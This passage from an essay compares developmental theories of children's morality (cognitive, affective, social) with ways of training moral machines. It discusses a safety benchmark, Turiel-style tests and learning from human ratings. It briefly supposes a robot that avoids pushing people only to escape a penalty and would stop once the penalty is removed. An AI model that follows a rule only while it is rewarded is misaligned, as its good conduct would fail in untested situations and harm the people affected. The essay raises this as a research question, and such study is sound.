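In the first ranking, pulling the lever scores only 0.002 higher than doing nothing, although it saves two lives. A researcher who looked only at the total score could easily miss this, so it helps that the program also reports how well the robot followed each norm.

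Rosen and colleagues found that existing methods for training agents to earn rewards within safety limits had important weaknesses in these worlds. The benchmark's great advantage is that it measures what an agent does rather than how well it explains itself. But the robot doesn't learn from anyone which norms matter or how to rank them. The people on the track have locations and can die, but they can't object to what the robot does. The robot therefore resembles Skinner's child, who meets a fixed set of penalties, more than Tomasello's, whose partners can complain or agree to change the rules.

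Turiel's questions would also be useful. A researcher could train a robot not to push people, tell it that pushing no longer brings a penalty, and see what it does. A robot that had learned only to avoid the penalty would no longer have a reason to hold back, though it might keep doing so for a while out of habit.

Burr and Keeling suggest that a machine could use people's emotional reactions as a guide to what is acceptable, instead of working everything out for itself. Training chatbots on human ratings is already a little like this. It also raises the old question about Bandura and McDonald's experiment of whether the learner's understanding has changed or only the answers. The ventriloquism hypothesis is the same objection applied to machines. A machine that learns from people's approval will also learn their prejudices.

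### Four questions for a designer

A theory can be right about children and useless to an engineer, or the other way round. These are rough verdicts on the three families:

| | Cognitive | Affective | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it precise enough to implement? | Learning rules from examples is. Stages are not. | Only after the designer decides what counts as distress and how much it matters | Rewards and sanctions are. A sense of "we" is not. |
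| Does human evidence support it? | Well, for children's use of facts and reasons. Less well for fixed stages. | Well, for a link between sympathy and helping. Less well for emotion as the source of judgements. | Well, for the effects of models and norms. How children come to understand norms is disputed. |
| Does it depend on a body, caregivers or peers? | Piaget's version needs peers. The formal models need only examples. | It needs something like a body, and Hoffman's version also needs parents. | It needs other agents who respond. |
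| Can behaviour show success? | It can show good judgements, but only partly the reasoning behind them. | It can show helping, but not feeling. | Largely, if the tests include new situations and bad norms |

The parts of these theories that are easiest to program don't always best explain moral development. Penalties are simple to implement, but on their own they don't explain well how a child comes to criticise a rule. Shared intentionality explains this better, but nobody has reduced it to an equation as simple as the one for learning from reward.

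The third question matters most for language models. They have no body or childhood, but they have learned from a vast record of people arguing, complaining and making excuses. This gives them much of what Heyes thinks children learn from conversation, but not the experience of having a friend stop playing with them when they cheat.

A designer can draw on more than one family of theories. A household robot might infer rules from examples, give weight to people's welfare and adjust to the customs of the home it works in. The designer would then have to specify in advance how much weight each concern should have when they conflict, a problem domain theorists also face with children.

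### Should a machine grow up like a child?

*Comparing Machines and Children* recalls Alan Turing's suggestion of building a program like a child's mind and educating it until it resembled an adult's. One objection is that a machine need not develop morality as people do. Children go through a period of thinking that a thief will be happy with the sweets he stole, and they readily treat whatever their group does as a rule. Nobody would want to reproduce these tendencies for their own sake. Some features of human development may also exist only because children have poor memories, little self-control and parents much bigger than they are.

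AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go well without studying any human games. The program started with the rules and improved by playing against itself. Each game had a definite winner, so the result always showed whether it had done well. Moral decisions have no such result, so whoever trains a moral machine needs another standard. In practice, that standard comes from people's judgements, including their disagreements.

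So the objection shows that machines need not copy the sequence in which children develop, and a machine is no worse for skipping stage 1. But the study of children is still relevant. A machine that can't tell an accident from an attack, or a harmful order from a harmless one, has a serious fault however it learned, and developmental psychologists know a good deal about how to find such faults.

How a machine learns could still matter if it affects what the machine does in situations nobody thought to test. Hoffman's theory implies that it does, because he holds that punishment alone does not lead a child to connect a rule with the victim. Engineers could test this by training two otherwise identical agents, one with penalties alone and the other with penalties and information about whom it had hurt and how. They could then give both agents a new way of causing harm that carried no penalty.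 If the second agent avoided it more often, that would be a practical reason to make machine training more like the way children learn.
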